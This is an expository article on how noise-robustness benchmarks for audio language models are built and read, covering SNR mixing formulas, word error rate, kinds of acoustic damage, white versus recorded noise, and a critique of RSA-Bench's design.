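# Robustness of audio language models to realistic noise: how benchmarks are built and what they show

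## Audio language models, noise and how a robustness test works

An audio language model is a language model that takes sound as input, usually through an audio encoder, and answers in text or speech. People use these models to transcribe meetings, ask questions about recordings and give spoken orders to software that carries them out. They often do so in kitchens, cars and open offices, where the microphone picks up other sounds along with the speech.

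The simplest robustness test uses recordings with known answers. The tester runs a model on the clean recordings, damages a copy of each one in a controlled way, runs the model on the damaged copies with the same instructions, and compares the two scores. Almost all the difficulty is in choosing the type of damage, setting its strength and deciding what counts as an error.

Noise is only one of the things that can upset these models. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models*, define robustness as consistent, reliable behaviour when the meaning that matters for the task stays the same, and they divide it into four kinds:

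- Environmental robustness is stability under noise, room reflections, channel distortion, accent, speaking rate and recording conditions.
- Interactional robustness is indifference to rewording, such as a rephrased prompt or a new order of answer options.
- Temporal robustness is the ability to keep track of long recordings and many turns of talk.
- Adversarial robustness is resistance to input that somebody has built to mislead the model.

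The tests in the following sections concern environmental robustness, and they cover noise, rooms and channels much more than accent or speaking rate. This category overlaps slightly with robustness to attacks, since Luo and colleagues cite work that used ordinary background noise as an attack. Their definition also requires that the meaning survive. If a passing lorry completely drowns out the word "fifteen", no listener could recover it from the sound, and a wrong answer reflects the noise more than the model.

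### From sound to language model

Most current audio language models have three parts. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which an audio encoder turns sound into compact vectors, a small adapter maps those vectors into the space the language model uses to represent words, and a large decoder, originally a text-only model, produces the output.

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that resamples sound to 16,000 samples a second and computes a mel spectrogram, which records the energy in each of 128 frequency bands. Each column of the spectrogram covers a 25-millisecond window, which moves forward 10 milliseconds at a time, giving 100 columns a second. The encoder compresses these sixteenfold, to 6.25 audio tokens a second, so each token covers about 160 milliseconds. A three-second command therefore reaches the language model as roughly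 19 tokens, and the difference between "fifteen" and "fifty" is probably in one or two of them. Any background noise is mixed with the speech before this processing starts, so each column contains the combined energy of both, and the encoder and language model can only separate them using what they learned in training.

The adapter starts with random weights, so it needs its own training. *FireRedAudio* (2026) describes a first stage that keeps the encoder and the language model fixed and uses transcription data to train only the adapter, which learns to compress the encoder's output and map it into the language model's input space. Training all three together from the start could let the untrained adapter's errors disrupt what the encoder and language model have already learned. *MoE Adapter for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) identifies two main types of adapter. SALMONN, an early audio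 language model, uses a Q-Former, a small network whose learned queries extract information from the encoder's output. Qwen2-Audio, Kimi-Audio and most other leading models use a simpler linear projection.

A cascade does without this join by transcribing the speech first and passing the text to a separate language model. *AuRA* (2026) points out that this design remains practical because it reuses mature speech recognisers. But the language model receives only the transcript, so transcription errors carry over, and tone of voice and background sounds, such as a dog barking, are lost.

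How much information a cascade loses by passing only a transcript to its language model depends on the task. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, measures this loss as I(A; Y) − I(T; Y), where A is the audio, T the transcript, Y the correct label, and I the mutual information, meaning how much one quantity reveals about another. The loss is close to zero for the topic of a news item but should be large for sarcasm. To compare cascades and audio language models fairly, Billa used the same language model in both, for instance by pairing the speech recogniser Whisper with the Llama model inside Ultravox, an open audio language model. On news topics these two systems agreed almost completely, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Ultravox therefore behaves much like a cascade that doesn't output its transcript. Qwen2-Audio agreed less closely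 with its matched cascade.

A babble of voices as loud as the speech generally hurt the audio language models more than Billa's stronger cascade. The cascade lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points across the text-based tasks, while the audio language models lost 3.9 to 12.7 on sentiment and commonsense questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 90.4% to 80.2% on the sentiment test, going from 2.0 points ahead of the cascade to 5.6 behind. This is decent evidence against assuming that direct access to the sound helps in noise. It is weaker evidence for cascades in general, because every cascade in the study used Whisper, which was trained on 680,000 hours of varied audio. The noisy speech also came from only two synthetic voices, and the audio language models tested are now old.

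### Setting the level of the noise

The simplest way to damage a recording is to add something to it:

y = s + g·n

The mixture y is the clean speech s plus the noise n multiplied by a gain g, where s, n and y are sequences of audio samples. The tester chooses g to reach a target signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the energy of the speech relative to that of the noise, in decibels. At 0 dB the two have equal energy, and below 0 dB the noise has more.

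Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, derive the gain from the root mean square (RMS) of each signal: square the samples, average them and take the square root. In those terms

SNR = 20·log₁₀( RMS(s) / RMS(g·n) )

The factor is 20 because energy grows with the square of amplitude. Multiplying every sample of the noise by g multiplies its RMS by g as well, so RMS(g·n) equals g·RMS(n). Dividing both sides by 20 and raising 10 to the power of each gives

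10^(SNR/20) = RMS(s) / (g·RMS(n))

and therefore

g = ( RMS(s) / RMS(n) ) · 10^(−SNR/20)

Suppose the speech has an RMS of 0.1, the noise has an RMS of 0.05, and the target signal-to-noise ratio is 5 dB. The speech RMS is 2 times the noise RMS, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562, so the gain g is 2 × 0.562, or about 1.12. This raises the noise slightly, to an RMS of 0.056, which is still below the speech. The gain would be 0.2 for a target of 20 dB and 2 for a target of 0 dB.

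The formula doesn't specify which part of the recording to measure, and that choice can matter as much as the target. If half of a clip is silence, averaging over the whole clip halves the measured energy of the speech. The formula then gives a lower noise level, and a nominal 5 dB becomes about 8 dB while the person is talking. *SQuTR* (2026), a benchmark of spoken search queries, trims the silence at both ends before measuring. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026) goes further and counts only the samples in which a detector finds active speech. It also measures after simulating the room, because a room changes the level of both speech and noise before they reach the microphone.

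Adding two waveforms together can also produce values larger than an audio file can hold. *SQuTR* rescales the finished mixture, which doesn't change the SNR. *RSA-Bench* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cuts off the peaks that exceed this limit, so its loudest mixtures may contain some distortion as well as the noise.

An SNR also doesn't specify the type of noise. White noise, which has equal energy at every frequency, is easy to generate, but it is steady, while recorded rain or voices vary over time. Results with white noise may therefore not hold for recorded noise, or the reverse.

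### Counting the errors

For transcription the usual measure is word error rate (WER). A program aligns the model's transcript with the correct one, the reference, and counts the words that the model substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a model transcribes "transfer fifteen dollars to my savings account" with "fifty" instead of "fifteen", it makes one substitution in seven words, a WER of 14%. Dropping "my" would also give a WER of 14%, but only the first mistake would transfer the wrong amount of money. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Back to Basics* about voice agents, which are systems that hold a spoken conversation and call tools to complete a user's task. They note that "delete" and "delete all" differ by only one word.

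WER can exceed 100% because a model can insert any number of words. Suppose it transcribes all seven words of the command correctly but adds the unspoken words "thank you for watching and see you next time". Nine insertions divided by seven spoken words give a WER of 129%. An empty transcript has seven deletions and a WER of 100%, so a transcript with invented words can score worse than an empty one.

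Saini and colleagues found that two of the smallest Whisper models, both with word error rates below 10% on clean speech, reached 117% and 137% in heavy noise, mostly by repeating phrases or making up sentences where little speech was audible. They don't cap such values at 100%, because they treat them as a sign that the model is making up text. In *RSA-Bench*, the audio language model Qwen3-Omni went from 1.7% on clean speech to 557% with four background sounds mixed in, which is more than five errors for every word spoken. A few runaway outputs can account for much of an average that high, so not every transcript was necessarily bad.

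The error count depends partly on how the texts are prepared and what unit is counted. Saini and colleagues lower-case both texts, strip punctuation and expand contractions before comparing them, so that "don't" and "do not" match. Tay and colleagues count characters instead of words for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Tasks other than transcription need other scores. Accuracy works for questions with one right answer, while free-form replies are often scored by another language model, called a model judge.

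### Kinds of acoustic damage

Additive noise is any noise that the mixing rule can produce, such as the sound of a fan, traffic or rain. It masks speech, and quiet consonants are the first to become inaudible.

Reverberation, the reflections of a sound in a room, differs from added noise because the interference comes from the speech itself. Each sound returns from the walls and overlaps the next, smearing the speech over hundreds of milliseconds. To simulate this, a tester convolves dry speech with a room impulse response, a record of how a room and a microphone position transform a short click. Each sample of speech produces a delayed and scaled copy of the response, and the copies add up. The usual measure of strength is RT60, the time the sound takes to decay by 60 dB, which Tay and colleagues set at 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 seconds. SNR may not capture this damage at all. Saini and colleagues,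 for example, count reflected speech as part of the signal, so a recording from an echoing hall could have an excellent SNR and still be hard to follow.

Channel damage comes later, in the microphone's electronics or on the line, and affects both the speech and the background sound. Telephone codecs such as GSM and G.711 work at 8,000 samples a second, so they cannot carry anything above 4 kHz, while most of the energy in consonants lies between 2 and 8 kHz. Clipping flattens the waveform where the input is too loud for the hardware. Lost packets remove short pieces of the signal. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue systems, imitates this loss with very aggressive compression. On read English, Tay and colleagues found that G.711 raised the average WER of seven recognition systems from 4.1% to 10.4%, and that clipping raised it to 15.6%.

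Competing speech is mathematically additive, and testers mix it into a recording by the same rule as rain. It deserves separate treatment because it can confuse a model as well as cover the target speech. Masking, the hiding of one sound by another, can come from overlapping energy, but it can also occur when the listener hears both voices well enough and follows the wrong one. A model may then return a perfect transcript of the wrong person. Not all lists of distortions include competing speech. The *ICASSP 2026 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2026) names seven distortions (additive noise, reverberation, clipping, bandwidth limitation, codec distortion, packet loss and wind noise), and a second talker is not among them. *Proactive for Uncertainty* gives interfering speech its own category.

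### A score in noise and sensitivity to noise

A robustness test can report two results for each model, its score in noise and its sensitivity to noise. Sensitivity is how far the score falls from the model's clean baseline, which is its score on the same items without the added noise. The two results can rank models in opposite orders.

In one *RSA-Bench* test, the model that scored higher in noise also lost more of its clean score. Zhang and colleagues gave models spoken arithmetic problems with a single outdoor sound mixed in. GPT-4o-Audio fell from 93% to 49%, a loss of 44 points, or 47% of its clean score. MERaLiON, a smaller model, fell from 74% to 46%, a loss of 28 points, or 38% of its clean score. Somebody choosing between them for use in a park would compare their scores in noise, but the losses are more useful for finding out which design copes better with noise.

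The scores in this test are all whole percentages, which would fit a set of about 100 questions. With that many questions, chance can easily move a score near 50% by five points, so a three-point lead in noise is close to a tie. The difference between the two losses is less likely to be due to chance.

Sensitivity is also misleading on its own. Qwen3-Omni lost 28 points on those problems, the same as MERaLiON, but it started at 91% and finished at 63%, well ahead of both other models. Phi-4 had the smallest loss in the comparison, dropping two points from 3% to 1%.

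## Tests with white noise and silence

White noise is the easiest way to degrade a recording. Testers can generate as much of it as they want with a random number generator and set its level with the gain formula, so they don't need to record any noise themselves. Papers about other topics often include white noise as a side experiment, and audio language models often seem robust to it.

### How much white noise the models tolerate

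*Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an audio language model can replace human raters. The model is given two spoken replies to the same request and picks the better one or declares a tie. For the noise test, the researchers turned rated text conversations into synthetic speech, added increasing amounts of white noise, and counted how many of GPT-4o-Audio's verdicts stayed the same. At 1 dB, where the noise has about four fifths of the energy of the speech, 85% of verdicts were unchanged for what they call chosen responses, 93% for responses not chosen, and 73% for ties. If, as these labels suggest, the noise was added to one response at a time, the 93% is weak evidence of robustness, because making the losing reply worse should not change the verdict.

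The researchers call this strong resistance to noise, since a judge that heard nothing would keep only 33% of its verdicts by chance. But that figure assumes that such a judge would pick evenly among the three options. If it always declared a tie when it heard nothing, it would keep all its ties and none of its other verdicts. Reordering the replies gives a more useful baseline. When the researchers swapped the order of the two replies without adding noise, GPT-4o-Audio gave inconsistent verdicts on about 10% of pairs. Noise at 1 dB therefore changed verdicts somewhat more often than reordering did, at least for ties. The task was also less sensitive to noise because choosing between two replies on their content takes only the gist of each, which a few lost words rarely change. Manakul and colleagues left out judgements of pronunciation and sound quality, where noise could change the right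 answer.

Mousavi, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models*, covered a wider range, from 20 dB down to −20 dB in steps of 10. They gave two open models, Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, multiple-choice questions about which animal is calling, which language somebody is speaking, and what gender or emotion a voice suggests. Two harder sets of questions used recordings that mixed speech, music and other sounds. Both models' scores held steady down to about 0 dB and then fell steeply.

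The steps are so wide that the fall could begin anywhere between 0 and −10 dB. These questions are also easy to answer from damaged recordings. The same models still performed well when the researchers silenced scattered chunks making up as much as 60% of each recording, presumably because a second or two of a voice is enough to recognise a language.

Transcription leaves much less room for error than multiple choice, since every word counts. *The Talking Robot* (2026), a study of robots that communicate by sound, tests Whisper on synthetic speech in a mixture of white noise and two deeper-sounding random noises. Whisper got 7.6% of characters wrong at 5 dB and 35.8% at 0 dB. The noise and the model both differ from those in the multiple-choice test, so the two results aren't exactly comparable, but robustness down to 0 dB on one task clearly doesn't guarantee it on another.

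### When the audio holds no evidence

At −20 dB the target sound has one hundredth of the energy of the noise, and a person would hear little except hiss. A model should then report that it can't make anything out. To see what the models did instead, Mousavi and colleagues had them write out their reasoning before answering. A judge model then rated how closely this reasoning matched the same model's reasoning for the clean recording, from 1 (contradictory) to 5 (identical in meaning).

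Audio Flamingo 3 still scored 3.57 at −20 dB on MMAU, one of the harder sets. It scored 3.65 when the recording was silenced, giving much the same description even though there was no sound. Qwen2.5-Omni often responded that no signal was audible, and its score on the animal questions dropped to 2.45 in noise and 2.35 in silence.

The similarity score measures invention only indirectly. Two explanations can be similar because both repeat the question and the answer options, and Qwen2.5-Omni itself scored 3.39 on MMAU in silence. A count of the sounds each model reported would be more convincing. Still, one model's explanations contained written admissions and the other's contained relatively few, which points to a real difference in behaviour that accuracy alone could hide.

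Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, tested six open models on written questions that need no audio. The questions covered arithmetic (GSM8K), science (ARC-Challenge) and many academic subjects (MMLU). Each question came with an irrelevant clip, which was five seconds of silence, five seconds of white noise, or a recorded sound such as rainfall, music or an animal call. Because the clips contain no speech, there is no SNR to set, so they fixed the noise at −40 dBFS, which is 40 dB below the loudest level a digital file can hold.

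They measured accuracy and also an influence rate, the share of questions on which the clip changed whether the answer was right:

influence rate = (n_ic + n_ci) / N

Here n_ic is the number of answers that went from incorrect to correct, n_ci is the number that went from correct to incorrect, and N is the number of questions. The influence rate includes changes that cancel out in the accuracy score. With silence attached, the smallest Qwen2.5-Omni solved 79.15% of the arithmetic problems, the same as with no audio, but its influence rate was 10.2% because about 5% of its answers turned wrong and another 5% turned right. With white noise attached, Phi-4-multimodal's accuracy on science questions fell from 78.8% to 74.4%, and its influence rate was 16.6%. These figures imply that about 10.5% of its answers turned wrong and 6% turned right.

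Some of the effect is probably ordinary sensitivity to the prompt, rather than to sound in particular. Both models always chose the most probable next word, so random sampling doesn't explain the differences in score, but any small change to the input can alter the course of a long calculation. When the researchers added a written instruction to focus on the useful text or audio, the Qwen model's arithmetic score without any clip fell by 1.4 points, slightly more than it had fallen with any of the three clips. Prompt sensitivity doesn't explain the whole effect, though, since accuracy fell further as the clips grew from 1 to 30 seconds and as the noise rose from −60 to −20 dBFS.

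Adding a clip to a text question affected correctness more often than changing the type of clip. In the Qwen model, adding any of the three clips (silence, white noise or a recorded sound) changed the correctness of about 10% of arithmetic answers. Replacing silence with white noise changed 5.7%, and replacing it with a recorded sound changed 8.6%. Phi-4-multimodal showed the same pattern. Silent audio and no audio are therefore not equivalent baselines.

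Li, Lin and Lee also tested voting, in which they sampled eight answers and kept the most common one. This cut the Qwen model's influence rate in silence from 10.2% to 4.3% and raised its accuracy. Voting also raised Phi-4-multimodal's score on science questions with and without audio, but the loss caused by recorded sounds grew from 3.4 to 7.5 points.

### What white noise leaves out

Recorded noise differs from white noise in how its energy is spread across frequencies and how it changes over time, and it sometimes carries meaning.

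The frequency difference can be large even when the SNR is identical. Suppose that 90% of the energy in a speech recording lies below 1 kHz, and that the recording covers everything up to 8 kHz. These are round numbers for illustration. White noise spreads its energy evenly, so one eighth of it (12.5%) falls below 1 kHz and seven eighths (87.5%) above. At an overall SNR of 0 dB the total energies are equal, and the SNR in each band depends only on the two shares:

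- below 1 kHz: 10·log₁₀(0.90 / 0.125) = +8.6 dB
- above 1 kHz: 10·log₁₀(0.10 / 0.875) = −9.4 dB

At an overall signal-to-noise ratio of 0 dB, noise with the same spectrum as the speech would leave 0 dB in both bands. White noise at the same overall level barely masks the vowels, which have most of their energy at low frequencies, but it masks many of the consonants. Even at an overall ratio of 10 dB, white noise leaves only +0.6 dB above 1 kHz, where speech-shaped noise would leave the full 10 dB.

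Performance here depends on the noise in a frequency band, rather than on how loud the speech in that band is. In *TELEVAL*, a benchmark of spoken Chinese questions, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) passed clean recordings through a filter that reduced frequencies at 1 kHz by about 40 dB and higher ones by more. Nine of eleven models lost six percentage points or fewer. The filter made the consonants extremely faint, but a model can still use a faint sound when no noise covers it.

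Time works in a similar way. Take a clip in which a dog barks for one tenth of the duration and is otherwise quiet. If the overall SNR is 0 dB and the speech is evenly spread, the bark packs all the noise energy into that tenth, so the SNR is −10 dB during the bark and the other nine tenths are clean. Whether the model answers correctly depends on which word the dog interrupted. White noise stays at close to 0 dB throughout and leaves no clean stretch to work from. (Even steady noise flickers slightly at random, and that flicker seems to interfere with speech too.)

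The third difference, meaning, matters because masking can come from confusion as well as from overlapping energy. Research on human hearing calls these informational and energetic masking. According to *Age-Related Differences in the Effects of Masker Cuing on Releasing Chinese Speech*, energetic masking suppresses the ear's response to part of the speech, while informational masking happens later, when the listener struggles to pick out the target or attend to it. Steady noise causes mainly energetic masking, while a competing voice causes both. *Multi-talker background and semantic priming effect* credits the distinction to the hearing researcher Brungart.

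*Determining the energetic and informational components of speech-on-speech masking* (Kidd, Mason and colleagues, 2016) separated the two kinds of masking by experiment. Listeners followed one talker against two or four others. The task became easier when the competing voices were of the other sex, came from a different direction or were played backwards. The researchers then deleted every fragment of the mixture in which the competing voices were stronger than the target, and played only the remaining glimpses of the target. Listeners now did equally well in all those conditions. The amount of overlap had been much the same in every condition, so the earlier differences must have come from confusion between voices.

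An audio language model has no ear, but it can fail in both ways, and white noise tests only for energetic masking.

### White and recorded noise at the same level

Measuring how much these differences matter requires running the same model on the same questions with white and recorded noise at equal SNR, which few published comparisons do. Comparing one paper's white-noise result with another's recorded-noise result doesn't help much, because the task changes as well. GPT-4o-Audio kept most of its verdicts when judging between two replies at 1 dB of white noise, but a single outdoor sound in *RSA-Bench* cut its arithmetic score by nearly half. Unlike those judgements, a spoken sum depends on every number in it.

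The fullest direct comparison is in *TELEVAL*. Li, Chen and colleagues asked eleven models the same 300 factual questions in synthetic Mandarin speech and mixed in five kinds of noise. White noise and babble, the blurred sound of many people talking at once, came from a standard noise collection. The environmental recordings included streets, music and birdsong. For the competing talkers, they took clean speech and placed it in a simulated room. Averaged over the eleven models, accuracy was 58% on clean speech and fell as follows:

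| Added noise | 10 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded environments | 56% | 49% | 40% |
| White noise | 54% | 42% | 30% |
| Babble | 57% | 45% | 22% |
| One competing talker | 54% | 39% | 20% |
| Several competing talkers | 54% | 36% | 13% |

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, the type of noise hardly mattered. At 0 and −5 dB, all eleven models did worse in white noise than in the environmental recordings, but white noise was easier than competing speech. Ten of the eleven models did better in babble than in white noise at 0 dB, while ten did worse in babble at −5 dB. A fixed correction, such as adding 3 dB, therefore could not convert a white-noise score into a babble score.

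The results for competing talkers look like informational masking. A single voice leaves gaps between words, so it should cover less of the question than steady noise does, but it did more harm at −5 dB. Alternatively, because the competing voice is louder than the question at that level, a model that answers it may have processed both voices accurately and reasonably treated the louder speaker as the user. Adding more voices fills the gaps. *Interactions among talker sex, masker number, and masker intelligibility in speech-on-speech recognition* describes the same effect in people, who get fewer chances to glimpse the target as the number of talkers grows.

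A second comparison found the opposite for recorded noise. In *SEE*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni 900 multiple-choice questions about music, environmental sounds and speech, and counted how many of its answers on clean audio stayed the same at −10 dB. It kept 74.8% in white noise, 73.5% in machine noise, 69.7% in crowd noise and 67.9% in traffic. White noise changed the fewest answers, though the difference from machine noise is small enough to be due to chance.

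Differences in recordings and questions may explain why recorded environments did less harm than white noise in one study and equal or greater harm in the other, though neither study tested this directly. "Recorded noise" covers both birdsong, which leaves most of the spectrum free, and dense traffic. Two thirds of the questions in *SEE* concern music and environmental sounds, and if much of the evidence for them lies at low frequencies, white noise would have left it fairly clear while traffic covered it.

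Zhang, Tian and colleagues also found directions in the encoder's internal activity that respond to pure noise but not to clean recordings. They measured how strongly each noisy input activated these directions, and later turned the measure into a denoising method. They argue that the reading depends on the intensity of the noise rather than its type, but their results only partly support this. On music and sound questions, the reading at −10 dB was 2.4 for white noise and 3.3 for machine noise, against 1.2 for clean audio, although the model lost about the same number of answers with either noise. On speech questions, white noise lowered the reading slightly, from 1.84 to 1.77, even though the model lost 22% of its clean answers, while traffic noise raised the reading to 2.68. Because the measure misses the effect of white noise on speech, it can't settle how white and recorded noise compare.

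*The Talking Robot* tested Whisper on noises that differed only in spectrum. At 5 dB, its character error rate was 7.9% in white noise, 9.2% in pink noise, which has equal energy in every octave, and 8.6% in brown noise, which has even more of its energy at low frequencies. White noise was slightly the least harmful, although the two-band example suggests it should do the most damage to consonants. This is weak evidence because the differences are small and the speech was synthetic, but it suggests that spectrum alone doesn't explain the gap between white and recorded noise.

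For *NOPE-HYPE*, researchers trained copies of Whisper and another speech model, SeamlessM4T, to translate English speech into Hindi text. They used 50 hours of audio each time and changed only the noise. White noise was the least effective of the training noises they compared. Whisper trained with it scored 5.5 points lower on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with a reference translation, than Whisper trained with simulated environments, and SeamlessM4T scored 2.5 points lower. Pink noise did better than white but worse than recorded or simulated environments. So learning to cope with hiss carries over only partly to other surroundings.

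### What synthetic noise is good for

White noise is still useful. Anyone with the same random seed can generate the same samples, without having to license or download a recording or choose which part of it to use. Its level hardly changes during a clip, so the nominal SNR is about equally accurate throughout, and it contains no words that a model could mistake for the user's. A drop in score therefore has few possible causes.

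White noise is well suited to dose-response curves, which show how performance changes as the noise gets louder. In *TELEVAL*, Qwen3-Omni scored 71% on clean speech and stayed between 67% and 68% from 20 dB down to 5 dB of white noise, then dropped to 59% at 0 dB and 46% at −5 dB. A test at 10 dB alone would have shown only a small drop, and a test at −5 dB alone would not have shown that most of the decline comes below 5 dB. With recorded noise, a tester who also changes the recording from level to level can't tell whether a change in the score comes from the loudness or from the sounds. Using the same recording at every level avoids that problem, but the curve then describes only that recording.

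Testers can also replace the original audio entirely with white noise or digital silence to check whether a model reports sounds that are not there. With ordinary recorded noise, an answer that mentions a voice or a barking dog might accurately describe the background. White noise and digital silence contain neither, so any such answer is invented. To test transcription in a similar way, testers can insert noise-filled gaps into human speech and look for words that nobody spoke. Adding a few silent or noise-only items takes almost no effort, and the correct response to each is that there is nothing to hear.

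## Mixing recorded sounds into clean speech

The usual next step after white noise is to add recordings of real sounds to speech recorded in quiet. *RSA-Bench*, by Zhang and colleagues, adds up to four sounds at once to imitate places such as a classroom or a field. Its results are hard to interpret because the noise also gets louder as more sounds are added.

### How RSA-Bench builds a noisy recording

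The speech comes from six existing datasets, one per task: LibriSpeech for transcription, IEMOCAP for recognising a speaker's gender, MELD for emotion, SpokenMQA for arithmetic, SLUE Phase-2 for questions about a spoken passage, and OpenHermes for spoken instructions. The noise comes from a collection of environmental recordings, which the researchers sorted by hand into four scenes:

| Scene | Sounds |
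|---|---|
| Pasture | cows, dogs, hens, sheep |
| Extreme Weather | heavy rain, wind, thunder, wind chimes |
| Classroom | ticking clock, coughing, typing, drinking |
| Outdoors | children playing, birdsong, a stream, footsteps on grass |

For each speech recording and scene, they draw K clips at random, with K running from 1 to 4. A clip that is shorter than the speech starts again from its beginning until the speech ends, and they cut a longer clip to length. Sample n of the fitted noise is therefore

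w̃[n] = w[n mod M]

where w is the original clip and M is its length in samples. If M is 80,000 (five seconds at 16,000 samples a second), sample 80,000 of the fitted noise is sample 0 of the clip again.

The next step matches the energy of each clip to that of the speech. With R_s for the RMS of the speech and R_k for that of the k-th fitted clip, the gain is

λ_k = R_s / R_k

This is the usual gain formula with a target of 0 dB. Finally, they add everything together and force the result into the range that an audio file can hold:

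x[n] = clip( s[n] + λ₁·w̃₁[n] + … + λ_K·w̃_K[n], −1, 1 )

The clip function replaces any value above 1 with 1 and any value below −1 with −1.

Each recording has 16 noisy versions, one for each combination of four scenes and four values of K, which makes 17 conditions with the clean one. Zhang and colleagues count more than 100,000 samples in the benchmark, made up of 16 versions each of about 6,800 recordings. The two smallest tasks have only 100 recordings each.

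### More sounds also make louder noise

Zhang and colleagues treat K as a measure of how complex the environment is, but it also changes the level of the noise. The energy of two sounds added together is the sum of their energies plus twice the average of their product. If the sounds are unrelated, that product is positive about as often as it is negative, and it averages out to roughly zero. K sounds that each have the same energy E as the speech therefore have a total energy of K·E, and

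SNR = 10·log₁₀( E / (K·E) ) = −10·log₁₀ K

This gives 0 dB for one sound, −3.0 dB for two, −4.8 dB for three and −6.0 dB for four.

A model may do worse with four sounds than with one because the sounds are mixed, or just because there is four times as much noise energy. Noise level alone can greatly reduce accuracy in this range. In *TELEVAL*, lowering the signal-to-noise ratio from 0 to −5 dB roughly halved average accuracy in babble.

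To separate the two effects, a tester would compare one sound with four sounds at the same total SNR. The table shows how far to multiply the energy-matched gain in each case:

| | Total SNR of 0 dB | Total SNR of −6 dB |
|---|---|---|
| One sound | × 1 (in *RSA-Bench*) | × 2 |
| Four sounds | × 0.5 | × 1 (in *RSA-Bench*) |

Comparing cells across a row shows the effect of loudness, and down a column the effect of the number of sounds. *RSA-Bench* has only the two cells on the diagonal, so loudness and the number of sounds change together. The missing cells can be filled without new recordings. The single-sound mixtures should use each of the four sounds in turn, so that both rows contain the same material.

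If the random draw never repeats a sound within a mixture, the children's voices are in a quarter of the Outdoors mixtures at K = 1 and in all of them at K = 4. Scores could then fall as K rises simply because the most harmful sound is present more often.

Zhang and colleagues also don't say whether a two-sound mixture reuses the clip from the one-sound mixture. If they drew new clips at each level, an item could get easier as the number of sounds (K) rises. SeaLLMs-Audio, one of the eleven models they tested, had a lower word error rate in the Pasture scene with two sounds (16%) than with one (19%). New clips could explain this drop, but so could a few transcripts that ran far longer than the speech.

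### An unclear scaling factor

These SNRs assume that each clip has the same energy as the speech, but the paper is inconsistent about this. It defines λ_k as the ratio that equalises the energies, then states that the experiments fix λ_k at 1. Both statements can be true only if every clip already had the same RMS as the speech it accompanied. Otherwise, the "1" may be a loose way of giving the intended energy ratio, in which case each sound is at 0 dB, or the researchers may have added the clips at whatever level they were stored.

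If the noise clips were mixed in at their stored levels, the SNR would differ from clip to clip. To take invented levels, if the speech had an RMS of 0.05, rain at 0.1 would give an SNR of −6 dB and a quiet clock at 0.005 would give +20 dB. The ranking of the scenes, with Outdoors generally hardest and Classroom easiest, could then partly reflect how loud the clips happened to be. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models do well in the Classroom scene because typing and similar noises leave gaps in which the speech is clear, but with stored levels, those noises might simply have been quiet.

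A later revision of the paper keeps both statements and compares its range of SNRs with those of WHAM! and LibriMix, two datasets for training systems to separate overlapping speech. WHAM! uses SNRs between −6 and +3 dB. If the energies were matched, *RSA-Bench* would use SNRs between −6 and 0 dB, which is within WHAM!'s range, so the comparison slightly favours that reading.

Anyone with the audio files could measure the true SNR. Subtracting a clean recording from its one-sound version leaves the noise as mixed, except where clipping has altered the samples, and the noise's RMS can then be compared with that of the clean recording. Whatever gain is used, the noise gets louder as K rises, because each unrelated sound adds energy.

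### Whether more sources are harder at the same level

Hearing researchers have run something close to the missing comparison, using competing talkers. *Interactions among talker sex, masker number, and masker intelligibility in speech-on-speech recognition* set the SNR against all the competing voices combined. Ten listeners picked out words spoken by one man while the level changed from trial to trial, to find the SNR at which they got half the words right. That SNR averaged −14.1 dB with one competing voice and −3.5 dB with four, so four voices were much harder than one at the same total level.

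Measuring the same results per voice, as *RSA-Bench* does, would make the number of talkers look more important than it was. Each of four equally loud voices has a quarter of the total energy, so the four-voice threshold would rise from −3.5 dB to +2.5 dB. The gap between one voice and four would grow from 10.6 dB to 16.6 dB, and the extra 6 dB would come only from the change in measurement.

The listeners also needed a higher SNR with more voices when the competing speech played backwards (−21.4 dB with one voice and −9.0 dB with four). The effect therefore doesn't depend on understanding the other talkers, which matters here because few of the sounds in *RSA-Bench* contain words. A likely cause is that each extra voice fills some of the gaps left by the others.

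Adding talkers to background babble makes speech harder to understand only up to a point. *Consonant identification in N-talker babble is a nonmonotonic function of N* (Simpson and Cooke, 2005) tested how well listeners identified consonants between vowels as the number of background talkers changed at a fixed SNR. Scores were lowest with 6 to 128 talkers and higher outside that range. In a control noise that copied the babble's changes in loudness, scores fell gradually as the number of talkers rose. That gradual fall is consistent with added talkers filling the quiet gaps in the background, but the partial recovery in real babble needs another explanation. Very large crowds may sound less like individual voices, which would make them less confusing.

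The similarity of competing sounds to the target can matter as much as their number. The ten listeners found two men's voices (threshold −2.0 dB) at least as hard to ignore as two men's and two women's voices together (−3.5 dB). Kidd and colleagues doubled the competing talkers from two to four, which added 3 dB of noise. Thresholds rose by more than 3 dB except in the baseline conditions, where the voices did not differ in sex, direction or playback. When voices are that hard to tell apart, two competing talkers may already cause most of the confusion.

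Audio language models may not behave like human listeners, but they also have to recover the words from the parts of the speech that the noise leaves clear. At a fixed total SNR, a second sound should therefore do more harm in the Classroom scene, where ticks and keystrokes leave gaps, than in heavy rain, which leaves very few. The fall in scores from K = 1 to K = 4 is probably due to both louder noise and more sounds, in proportions that differ between scenes.

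### Are the children's voices to blame?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the Outdoors scene to sounds that resemble speech. They give laughter as the example in their January 2026 text and children playing in their July abstract. They did not test either sound separately.

The stream is another candidate. It is probably a continuous sound with energy at many frequencies, much like the rain in the Extreme Weather scene, which the paper describes as a "spectral blanket". The Classroom scene slightly weakens the explanation, because it includes coughing, a human vocal sound, and is still the easiest of the four.

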